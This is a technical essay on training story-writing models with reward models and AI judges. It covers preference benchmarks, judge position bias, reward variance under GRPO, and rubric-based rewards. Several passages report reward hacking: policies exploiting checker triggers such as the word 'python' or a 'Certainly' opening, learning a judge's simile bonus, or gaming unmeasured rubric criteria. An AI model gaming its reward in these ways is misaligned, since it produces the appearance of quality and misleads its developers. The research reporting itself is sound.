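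When a request is underspecified, a simpler remedy is for the policy to ask what the user wants, such as how long a story should be, before writing. But developers who rely on AI judges may train the policy not to ask. Zhang and colleagues found that, on unclear requests, an AI judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.9 out of 10 and gave responses that covered several interpretations an average of 8.5.

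### When one default has to serve everyone

Some products can't adapt to each reader. A public library might put a story generator on its website for visitors without accounts, and the generator has to pick a style when a visitor asks only for a story. If 60 percent of visitors prefer restrained endings, always writing restrained endings gives 60 percent of visitors the ending they prefer. Matching the split, by writing restrained endings at random 60 percent of the time, does so for only 52 percent ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4$), because many visitors in each group get the ending the other group prefers. By this count, the policy that follows the majority 98 percent of the time is close to the best the library can do.

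Averaging also reduces the random error present in any set of judgements, and it suits the many features on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether the last sentence is finished. It prevents a small group with strong views from setting the style for everyone else.

The count treats all readers as caring equally, and it covers only one story at a time. A visitor who likes warm endings and uses the site every week would be disappointed almost every week. The library could reduce that disappointment by letting visitors ask for a different style, provided that training on the default hasn't made the policy bad at writing it. The library would also have to decide whose preferences to average. The votes in MultiPref come from 189 people recruited online, and those in HelpSteer2 come from about 1,000 workers in the United States. Neither group was chosen to represent library visitors.

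## How well reward models and AI judges recognise good writing

Library visitors' preferences can guide training only if the scorer that replaces the visitors can tell which of two stories they would prefer. Researchers test a scorer on pairs of texts that people have already compared, counting how often it picks the text people preferred. Random guessing is right about half the time. A scorer can also do well without recognising good writing if the rejected texts have obvious faults, such as a library-book story that breaks off in mid-sentence.

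### A test without obvious errors

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such easy cases. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) in genres from poetry and fiction to speeches and product reviews. Two creative writing instructors drafted the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the drafts into full prompts, and the instructors checked the results. One prompt asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and an automatic filter discarded about 15 percent of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

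Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. All had passed a test in critiquing creative texts and completed eight hours of training, including 50 practice examples and discussion of their disagreements. The researchers accepted a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for other explanations of the preference, such as a large difference in length.

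Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7 percent on these pairs, and fourteen prompted AI judges averaged 53.9 percent. The best of three generative reward models reached 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese.

Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7 percent with the 95 percent that reward models reach on RewardBench, a benchmark that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. They conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors. The contrast supports this, but the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and texts. A more direct test would pair the discarded responses with acceptable ones and score those pairs with the same models. If the conclusion is right, the models should do much better on these pairs.

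### Weak points in the results

The 81.8 percent comes from one of three generative models. The other two scored 56.8 and 62.5 percent in English, no better than the best score-only model's 62.6 percent. The best and worst of the three have the same number of parameters and both write out their reasoning, so neither size nor written reasoning alone can explain the 25-point gap between them. The paper's discussion gives 62.5 percent as the best result for a bilingual reward model, which contradicts its results table. Someone should replicate the 81.8 percent result before developers rely on it.

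The table probably contains a copying error too. Two score-only models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 27 billion, have identical English scores in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. The main finding still holds without both rows, since leaving them out raises the score-only average from 52.7 to just 54.7 percent. But the paper also uses the 27-billion-parameter model as evidence that larger reward models are no better, and the likely error weakens that argument.

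The model that scored 62.6 percent did well above guessing, even though the average was near 50 percent. On 1,200 pairs, chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 points either way. AceMath, one of the other three score-only models, comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so its low scores are weak evidence about reward models trained on general preferences.

Ying and colleagues also report that accuracy varies widely between genres, with one model getting only 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores in the paper are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests they are based on about 11 pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 per category. If so, the model got 2 of 11 pairs right, which would sometimes happen by guessing.

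Preferred and rejected texts were only loosely matched for length. In English, preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. Much of this gap comes from a few very long texts, since the medians are 962 and 792. The preferred texts also varied three times as much in length, which Ying and colleagues take as a sign that creative texts come in many sizes while mediocre ones resemble one another. Annotators may also have given some credit for length itself. A scorer that always chose the longer text might therefore do better than chance, though the averages don't show by how much.

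In most pairs, one text was clearly better. Preferred English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and rejected ones 1.6. The guidelines reserve a score of 1 for texts with awkward wording or a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph, so some rejected texts had faults that a scorer could have learned to spot. This makes the general models' low accuracy harder to attribute to the difficulty of the pairs.

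### What upvotes can teach

A reward model trained on comparisons of stories does much better, at least on similar stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer prompts with stories and readers upvote the ones they like. It has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing, and the preferred story in each pair is the one with more upvotes.

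Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also required at least 10 upvotes per story and a sizeable gap in upvotes between the two. The longer story won in 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula reached 78 percent accuracy on the test. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73 percent, and most small open models scored below 60 percent. Careful selection of pairs mattered more than quantity. A 1-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 65 percent when the researchers ignored posting times in selecting pairs, and at about 70 percent when they ignored length, even though these datasets had 9 and 23 times as many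 pairs.

Upvotes measure what the forum's readers enjoyed among the stories they happened to see. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. They acknowledge that humour, timing and the author's reputation also affect votes. A story about a man's library book might well get more upvotes if the librarian turns out to be his long-lost sister than if she silently stamps the book.

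The trained model did less well on other writing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each 64. Crowd workers preferred its "best" story in only 56.4 percent of comparisons. The researchers also tested their best reward model on five sets of writing comparisons from another group, which mostly involve edited or AI-written text. It did best on a set of style imitations, at 67 percent, but over all 4,736 pairs it was right 52 percent of the time, about as often as the general reward models on WritingPreferenceBench. Training on comparisons helps, but apparently only when they involve the same kind of text and the same kind of reader as the test.

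### Whether written reasoning helps

*LitBench* and *Beyond Correctness* report opposite results on whether reasoning helps a model judge writing. For *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues trained one model to pick the better of two stories by answering only "A" or "B", and it was about as accurate as the model that gives only a score. When they trained such models to write out their reasoning first, by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations, accuracy fell to 72 percent.

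In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to compare stories, using about 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair twice, once with the stories in each order. The researchers kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, which left about 1,400 pairs. They first trained the reward model to imitate those analyses. They then trained it with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on others where several AI judges agreed, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

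On 500 new pairs judged by screenwriters, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 63.1 percent after imitation training and 68.3 percent after reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 62 percent, and a 32-billion-parameter model that outputs only a score got 54.1 percent.

The reasoning model in *LitBench* went through only the imitation stage of training. Imitation teaches a model to produce a plausible analysis, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever reasoning leads to the right verdict. The amount of data may also matter. A score-only model trained on more than 40,000 comparisons can learn a forum's taste directly, while one trained on a few thousand may need to draw on what the language model has already learned about stories. Neither explanation has been tested directly. It is also unclear how fair the score-only comparison was, because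 Li and colleagues describe screenwriters' labels in the main text but say in an appendix that the preference data for both kinds of reward model came from AI annotations.

The table compares the three tests. The reward models in the first row were general-purpose, and those in the last two rows were trained on comparisons of stories.

| Test | Who set the labels | Score-only reward models | Reward models with written reasoning | Prompted AI judges |
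|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Trained annotators | 47–63% | 57–82% | 46–69% |
| LitBench | Reddit readers | 78% (best) | 72% | 58–73% |
| Li and colleagues' story pairs | Screenwriters | 52–54% | 65–68% | 60–62% |

### Newer judges and the order of the texts

More recent AI judges still often fail to recognise the better piece of writing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. GPT-5.2 got 53 percent right, Kimi-K2.6 56, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58 and GLM-5.1 59. The best result, 64 percent, came from Qwen3-32B, a smaller and older model. With so few pairs, gaps of a few points could be chance, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, general ability didn't guarantee good judgement of prose among the models tested.

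Giving the judges a rubric made little difference. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57 percent and changed every other judge's by less than 1.5 points. Guidance helped far more on a task with a clear standard, judging whether a long analysis had reached the correct answer. There, a reference answer raised the judges' average accuracy from 55 to 82 percent.

Many of the judges' mistakes on creative writing came from the order of the texts. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the texts swapped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position both times for 62 percent of pairs, which means that it contradicted itself about which text was better. Such a judge is right once and wrong once on each of these pairs. If $q$ is the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts and $a$ is the accuracy on the rest, then, leaving ties aside,

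$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{q}{2}+(1-q)\,a$$

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $q$ is 0.62 and the accuracy is 0.584, so $a$ is about 0.72. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on only 11 percent of pairs, but its $a$ is about 0.57, so the two judges have similar overall accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often couldn't separate the texts but was fairly reliable when its verdict stayed the same after the swap, while Kimi-K2.6 gave consistent verdicts that were little better than guesses. Discarding the contradictory verdicts, as Li and colleagues did with Gemini's, would leave a developer with fewer but better comparisons from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and would hardly improve those from Kimi-K2.6.

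Judges that score one story at a time can also fail by giving every story the same score, which would leave a policy nothing to learn from. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had 115 people rate the creativity of 100 Reddit stories and 100 AI stories. On average, people rated the two groups about equally, at 3.2 and 3.3 out of 5. An AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave all 100 AI stories a 5.

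The judge did vary its scores for the human stories, but they correlated only weakly with people's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for creativity and 0.31, the highest, for elaboration, or richness of detail. The judge's creativity scores followed its elaboration scores most closely, whereas people's creativity ratings were more closely tied to novelty, originality and surprise. Tutone and colleagues tested only one, fairly old judge, and each story had just over two human ratings on average. Ratings that noisy would lower the correlation even for a good judge, but they can't explain the hundred perfect scores.

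### How accurate a scorer could be

Readers may not agree often enough for any scorer to do much better than 56 or 64 percent. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of imitated authors, agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among trained writers and only 0.08 among general readers. Agreement on closeness to an author's style was 0.58 and 0.10, respectively.

These figures set a rough upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a share $p$ of readers prefers the first text in a pair. Two randomly chosen readers then agree with probability

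$$p^2+(1-p)^2=\tfrac12+2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

If readers choose each kind of text about equally often overall, kappa is defined so that average agreement is $(1+\kappa)/2$. The average of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ is therefore $\kappa/4$. A perfect scorer always picks the majority's choice, so it matches a random reader with probability $\tfrac12+|p-\tfrac12|$. The average of $|p-\tfrac12|$ can't exceed the square root of the average square, which gives

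$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

The limit is 64 percent for general readers judging quality and 82 percent for trained writers. The trained writers' limit rises by a few points if we allow for their strong preference for human text over the prompted models' text. One general reader would predict another's choice only 54 percent of the time. If the crowd workers in the *LitBench* experiment disagreed as much as these general readers, the reward model, at 56.4 percent, was slightly more accurate than another person would have been.

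The limit applies to predicting one reader's verdict. The combined verdict of many readers is steadier, so a model can reach 78 percent on upvotes even if individual forum readers often disagree. On WritingPreferenceBench, at least two of the three annotators agreed with each label, so annotators matched the labels at least 67 percent of the time on average. Most of the general reward models and AI judges scored below that, so disagreement between people doesn't explain all of their errors.

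The limit also depends on who judges, and different groups can prefer different writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that most expert judges preferred human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7 percent of pairs, while most lay judges did so in 44 percent. When the AI writing came from models fine-tuned on individual authors, the gap between the two groups shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7, possibly because there were fewer clichés for the experts to dislike.

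Earlier studies also conflict on whether readers prefer AI or human writing. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) list experiments in which ordinary readers preferred AI poems to those of canonical poets, and others in which literary experts consistently chose the human text. They grouped readers by the features that predicted their choices and found two main types. One type, mostly lay readers, favoured accessible text with a rich vocabulary.

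Hiring experts to label the comparisons would therefore give a developer a signal that is easier to predict, and a reward model trained on it might learn to penalise clichés such as a heart that pounds like a drum. But these studies suggest that many visitors to the library's website wouldn't have minded the cliché, and that some would have preferred the story that contained it.

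## Why rewards that barely separate responses slow learning

A policy can learn very little from a scorer that ranks stories correctly. Suppose a judge puts four versions of the library-book story in the order a good editor would, but scores them 7.03, 7.02, 7.01 and 7.00. In the simplest form of GRPO, the best story gets an advantage of +0.015 and the worst −0.015, so training hardly changes the policy. Scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 would give the same ranking, with advantages 200 times larger.

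Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this effect through reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two responses the policy writes independently. In other words, it is half the average squared gap between their scores. Accuracy, by contrast, ignores how far apart a scorer places two responses. Reward variance also depends on the policy, because it covers only the responses that the policy is likely to write. And it depends on the scale of the scores (multiplying them by 10 multiplies the variance by 100), so a fair comparison of reward models has to put their scores on the same scale.

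When reward variance is low, even the ideal update, averaged over every story the policy might write, is small. This is a separate problem from noise in the gradient estimate, which arises because a developer who trains on four stories per prompt would get a somewhat different update from another four. Sampling more stories reduces the noise but doesn't change the reward variance.

### A lower bound on training time

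Razin and colleagues prove a limit on how fast a policy can improve. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by an amount $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\big)^{1/3}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start and the average runs over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. With $C$ fixed, cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time 10 times longer. The same limit applies to gains in true quality, even though the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

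The proof starts from the size of the gradient. Since the policy gradient weights each response by its advantage, a standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}$$

so rewards that are close together give a small gradient. This alone wouldn't prove that training is slow, because the gradient might grow quickly after the first few steps. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, which prevents such rapid growth and keeps the policy near its starting point for a long time.

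The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, but real training estimates each gradient from a few responses. It also gives only a lower bound on learning time, so high reward variance allows fast learning but doesn't guarantee it. In principle, the network's outputs could become much more sensitive to its weights during training, which would weaken the bound.

### Accurate teachers can be slow

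Razin and colleagues derive two consequences for tabular policies, which are simplified policies with a separate adjustable number for each complete response. In a real language model, making one story more likely also changes the probability of similar stories.

As a result, a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true quality arbitrarily slowly, while an almost entirely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good response a high score and all the others low scores, ranking those others mostly in the wrong order. The policy learns to write the one good response, so the errors in ranking the rest hardly matter. Accuracy still helps in longer training, where accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking. Accuracy is also all that matters if a developer skips training and instead has the policy write several stories and keeps the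 one with the highest score.

The other consequence is that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to stories in which the librarian silently stamps the book and 0 to all others. If a policy writes that ending half the time, the reward variance is 0.25. If it does so once in 200 attempts, the variance is about 0.005, or one-fiftieth as large, and the minimum training time is 3.7 times longer if $C$ stays the same.

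### Testing the theory

To test this against a known standard of quality, Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of comparisons that used the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's rewards by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct. The table leaves out two of the five trained models.

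| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on responses from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on the policy's responses | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on none of the policy's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, partly shrunk | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

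They then used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Training with the partly shrunk reward model raised true quality, as measured by ArmoRM, considerably more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after an early stage of training had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

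The shrunk model was unsurprisingly slow, as it gave almost no signal on half of the prompts. But even training on the unaltered ArmoRM raised ArmoRM's own score more slowly in the first couple of epochs than training on a less accurate reward model did. With longer training, the gains from such less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

The correlations come from only six reward models. In other set-ups, the correlation between variance and true quality fell to 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy, 0.39 with a different standard of quality, and 0.26 when the policy had first been fine-tuned on the reward models' training data. Variance was a much better predictor of how fast the policy raised the score it was trained on, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98.

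High variance didn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the most effective one differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but was the least accurate. Training a Pythia-1B policy with RM-Gemma-2B raised that reward model's score by 0.47 but true quality by only 0.11. The most effective reward model for that policy raised its own score by 0.32 and true quality by 0.18.

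### Dividing by the standard deviation

Multiplying all the rewards by a number such as 10 to get larger updates may not help. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that learning was still slow after they rescaled rewards that barely separated responses. They suspect that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few responses is mostly noise, which rescaling also enlarges.

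DeepSeek's original GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the mean reward for each prompt's group of responses and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts at a maths problem with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Four stories with scores of 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 and 7.1 have a standard deviation of 0.05, so their advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. A difference of 0.1 points between two stories therefore produces the same gap in advantage as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

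Now suppose the stories deserve these scores, but the judge's typical error is 0.3. The judge might give them 7.3, 6.9, 7.1 and 6.7. After the division, the advantages are about +1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and −1.3, and training moves the policy away from both better stories. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this judge scores a story that deserves 7.1 above one that deserves 7.0 only 59 percent of the time.

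*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by writing each reward as $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the true value and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The share of the variance that reflects real differences is then roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}=\frac{0.0025}{0.0025+0.09}\approx 3\%$$

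for the four stories. The division scales the whole group to a standard size, so nearly all of the resulting update is noise.

Without the division, the advantages are +0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.3. They still point the wrong way, but they have less influence relative to those from other prompts. Suppose that on another prompt three stories score 7 and the fourth, which breaks off in mid-sentence, scores 3. The advantages there are +1, +1, +1 and −3. The squared advantages add up to 12 for this group and 0.2 for the first, so the group with the obvious fault has far more effect on training. With the division, the squared advantages add up to 4 in both groups.

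*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, gives a similar case with eight responses. If one response scores a single step higher on the rating scale than the other seven, it gets the same advantage as one complete success among seven failures. When the differences are no larger than the noise, the sign of an advantage depends on who happened to provide the ratings. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the division preserves only which one scored higher.

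Leaving out the division improved creative writing in one test. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against a Bradley–Terry-style reward model had a win rate on creative-writing prompts of 61.1 percent with the division and 68.1 percent without it, as judged by GPT-4o. The error ranges of the two figures overlap slightly. Win rates on general requests also rose by about 4 points without the division. But when the reward also favoured responses that differed in meaning from the rest of their group, leaving out the division barely changed the creative-writing win rate (69.7 percent with it and 68.8 percent without).

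On maths, dividing by the standard deviation had little effect in either direction. Pass-or-fail rewards from a checker contain little noise, and their spread doesn't vary much. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the largest possible standard deviation is only about 1.5 times the smallest, whereas decimal story scores have no such limit. The division can help when rewards are reliable and success is rare. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting it can make advantages nearly 3 times smaller in groups of 8 and up to 10 times smaller in groups of 64 to 128.

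Omitting the division stops noisy groups from dominating training, but the policy still needs more scores to learn which stories are better. If the 0.1-point difference is between restrained and warm endings, the judge would have to score about 72 stories of each kind to reduce the standard error of the measured difference to 0.05. The smaller updates make the policy learn slowly from these 144 stories, which is better than quickly fitting the scoring errors in four.

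### When every response gets the same score

Four stories with identical scores give no update, though the developer has paid to generate them, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores would make each advantage zero divided by zero, so *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting it to zero.

The policy can still change when every response to a prompt gets the same reward, because the KL penalty doesn't depend on the rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained on 190 maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates, which kept the policy close to the reference model without improving its ability.

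Prompts with low but non-zero reward variance can harm training. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted the training prompts for AI agents into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was the same in every group. The penalty and bonus therefore dominated the updates on the lowest-variance prompts. The agents' reasoning drifted towards templates that looked varied but had little to do with the prompt. Training only on the highest-variance prompts reduced this problem and improved performance in planning, maths, web navigation and programming.

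*DAPO* (2025) drops prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Such prompts become more common as the policy improves, because it answers more prompts correctly on every attempt. With this filtering, training reached the same performance in fewer steps, but the policy has to write full responses to a prompt before the program can drop it. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) reduces this wasted generation by predicting each prompt's difficulty beforehand and keeping those of medium difficulty.

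For graded rewards, *Generative Reasoning Recommendation via LLMs* (2025) rejects groups whose variance is exactly zero. That rule would catch few groups of stories with decimal scores, because random error in the judge is enough to make the scores differ. Choosing the prompts with the highest variance may also favour prompts on which the judge is erratic. A developer could check for this by having the judge score each story twice, independently, since only real differences between stories should appear in both sets of scores.

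Sampling more responses helps when good ones are rare. If the policy writes a restrained ending once in 200 attempts, a group of 8 stories contains at least one about 4 percent of the time. A group of 64 does so about 27 percent of the time but takes eight times the compute. In Tutone and colleagues' study, a Llama judge gave all hundred AI stories 5 out of 5. A finer scale can separate stories that tie like this, if the judge can detect the finer differences. Comparing the stories in pairs can also break ties.

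A developer can also add a second reward. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines an accuracy reward with a diversity reward, so rewards can still vary within a group whose accuracy scores are all equal. In such a group, though, the policy learns only to give more diverse responses, which may not make a story better.

### How much error training tolerates

The noise in a reward can be larger than the real differences between responses, so it matters how much error reinforcement learning can tolerate. Most of the evidence comes from maths and programming, where researchers can corrupt a correct reward on purpose. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. It distinguishes random errors, which depend on nothing in the response except whether it is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on a feature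 such as its format or a keyword.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones. If the true reward is $r^*$ (1 or 0), the average reward the policy receives is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves a signal that random errors have scaled by $J$. A judge that is right 60 percent of the time on both good and bad stories has a $J$ of 0.2. If its errors are random, the policy should still learn in the right direction, but at about a fifth of the speed. At 50 percent accuracy on both, $J$ is zero and the judge provides no learning signal.

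Experiments roughly support this. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of maths questions, which also makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent when trained with correct rewards. With 50 percent flipped, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

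How the errors are spread matters too. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted the results of programming tests. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping every reward in up to 15 percent of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping the rewards of 10 percent of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

With a KL penalty, random errors can also lower the level that training eventually reaches. They shrink the reward but not the penalty, so with a $J$ of 0.2, a penalty weight of 0.1 acts like one of 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) corrects the rewards for known error rates, but the correction becomes noisier as $J$ shrinks. For taste, the error rates are also unclear, because no reference answer shows which verdicts are mistakes.

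Systematic errors can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Systematically rejecting some correct answers had effects similar to random noise, but systematically accepting some wrong ones sometimes stopped progress early and sometimes destroyed performance. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6 percent when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent when the checker accepted responses that opened with "Certainly". The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. These outcomes depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much reward it earned by doing so, and the overall error rate didn't predict them.

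Wrong answers in the training data fall between these cases, since a policy can't produce them at will. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used the model's own mistakes as reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that scores on maths benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They also cite experiments in which AI judges with 81 percent accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, though Qwen had tolerated random flips on 40 percent of questions.

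These results may not carry over well to other models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve under rewards that contain no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but some of the apparent tolerance for noise may come from what Qwen learned before reinforcement learning.

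When stories differ only slightly in quality, even a mild systematic error in judging them is serious. Suppose restrained endings deserve 0.1 points more than warm ones, and the judge has a random error of 0.3 and also adds 0.2 points to any story with a simile. Over thousands of stories the random errors average out, but the simile bonus remains, and it is twice as large as the reward for a better ending. The bonus also raises the reward variance, so the policy may learn faster than it would from an unbiased judge, but much of what it learns will be to add similes.

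## Training on rubrics and pairwise comparisons, and how models exploit them

A judge with a hidden bias toward similes might score stories more fairly if it had to answer specific questions about them. A developer can ask whether the library-book story contains a cliché and whether its ending follows from what came before, instead of asking for a mark out of 10. A developer can also ask which of two stories is better. Either method turns a vague quality into a number that GRPO can use, but a policy trained heavily to increase that number may exploit whatever it doesn't measure.

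### A checklist as a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common fault, called pitfalls, have a weight of 0.9.

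A rubric for the library-book story might check that a man returns a book forty years late (essential), that the ending follows from earlier events (important), that the library has one concrete detail (optional) and that the story avoids clichés (pitfall). A story that fails only the cliché criterion scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69, while one that fails only the ending criterion scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. The second story ranks higher only because somebody chose to give avoiding clichés more weight (0.9) than the ending (0.7).

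Adding up the answers also discards information. Ten yes-or-no answers can carry up to 10 bits, but if the criteria have equal weights, the total has only 11 possible values and carries at most 3.5 bits. The total doesn't show the policy which criteria it failed. In another version of the method, which did best overall, the judge avoids fixed weights by reading the whole rubric and giving one mark from 1 to 10.

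Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best version trained with rubrics beat one trained on the judge's marks without a rubric by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7 percent on a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse because it missed what particular questions required.

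In a smaller experiment, they trained on HealthBench's own prompts and varied what the judge had to work with.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

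A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. For fiction, the reference would have to be a particular story, and a rubric based on it would tend to favour similar stories.

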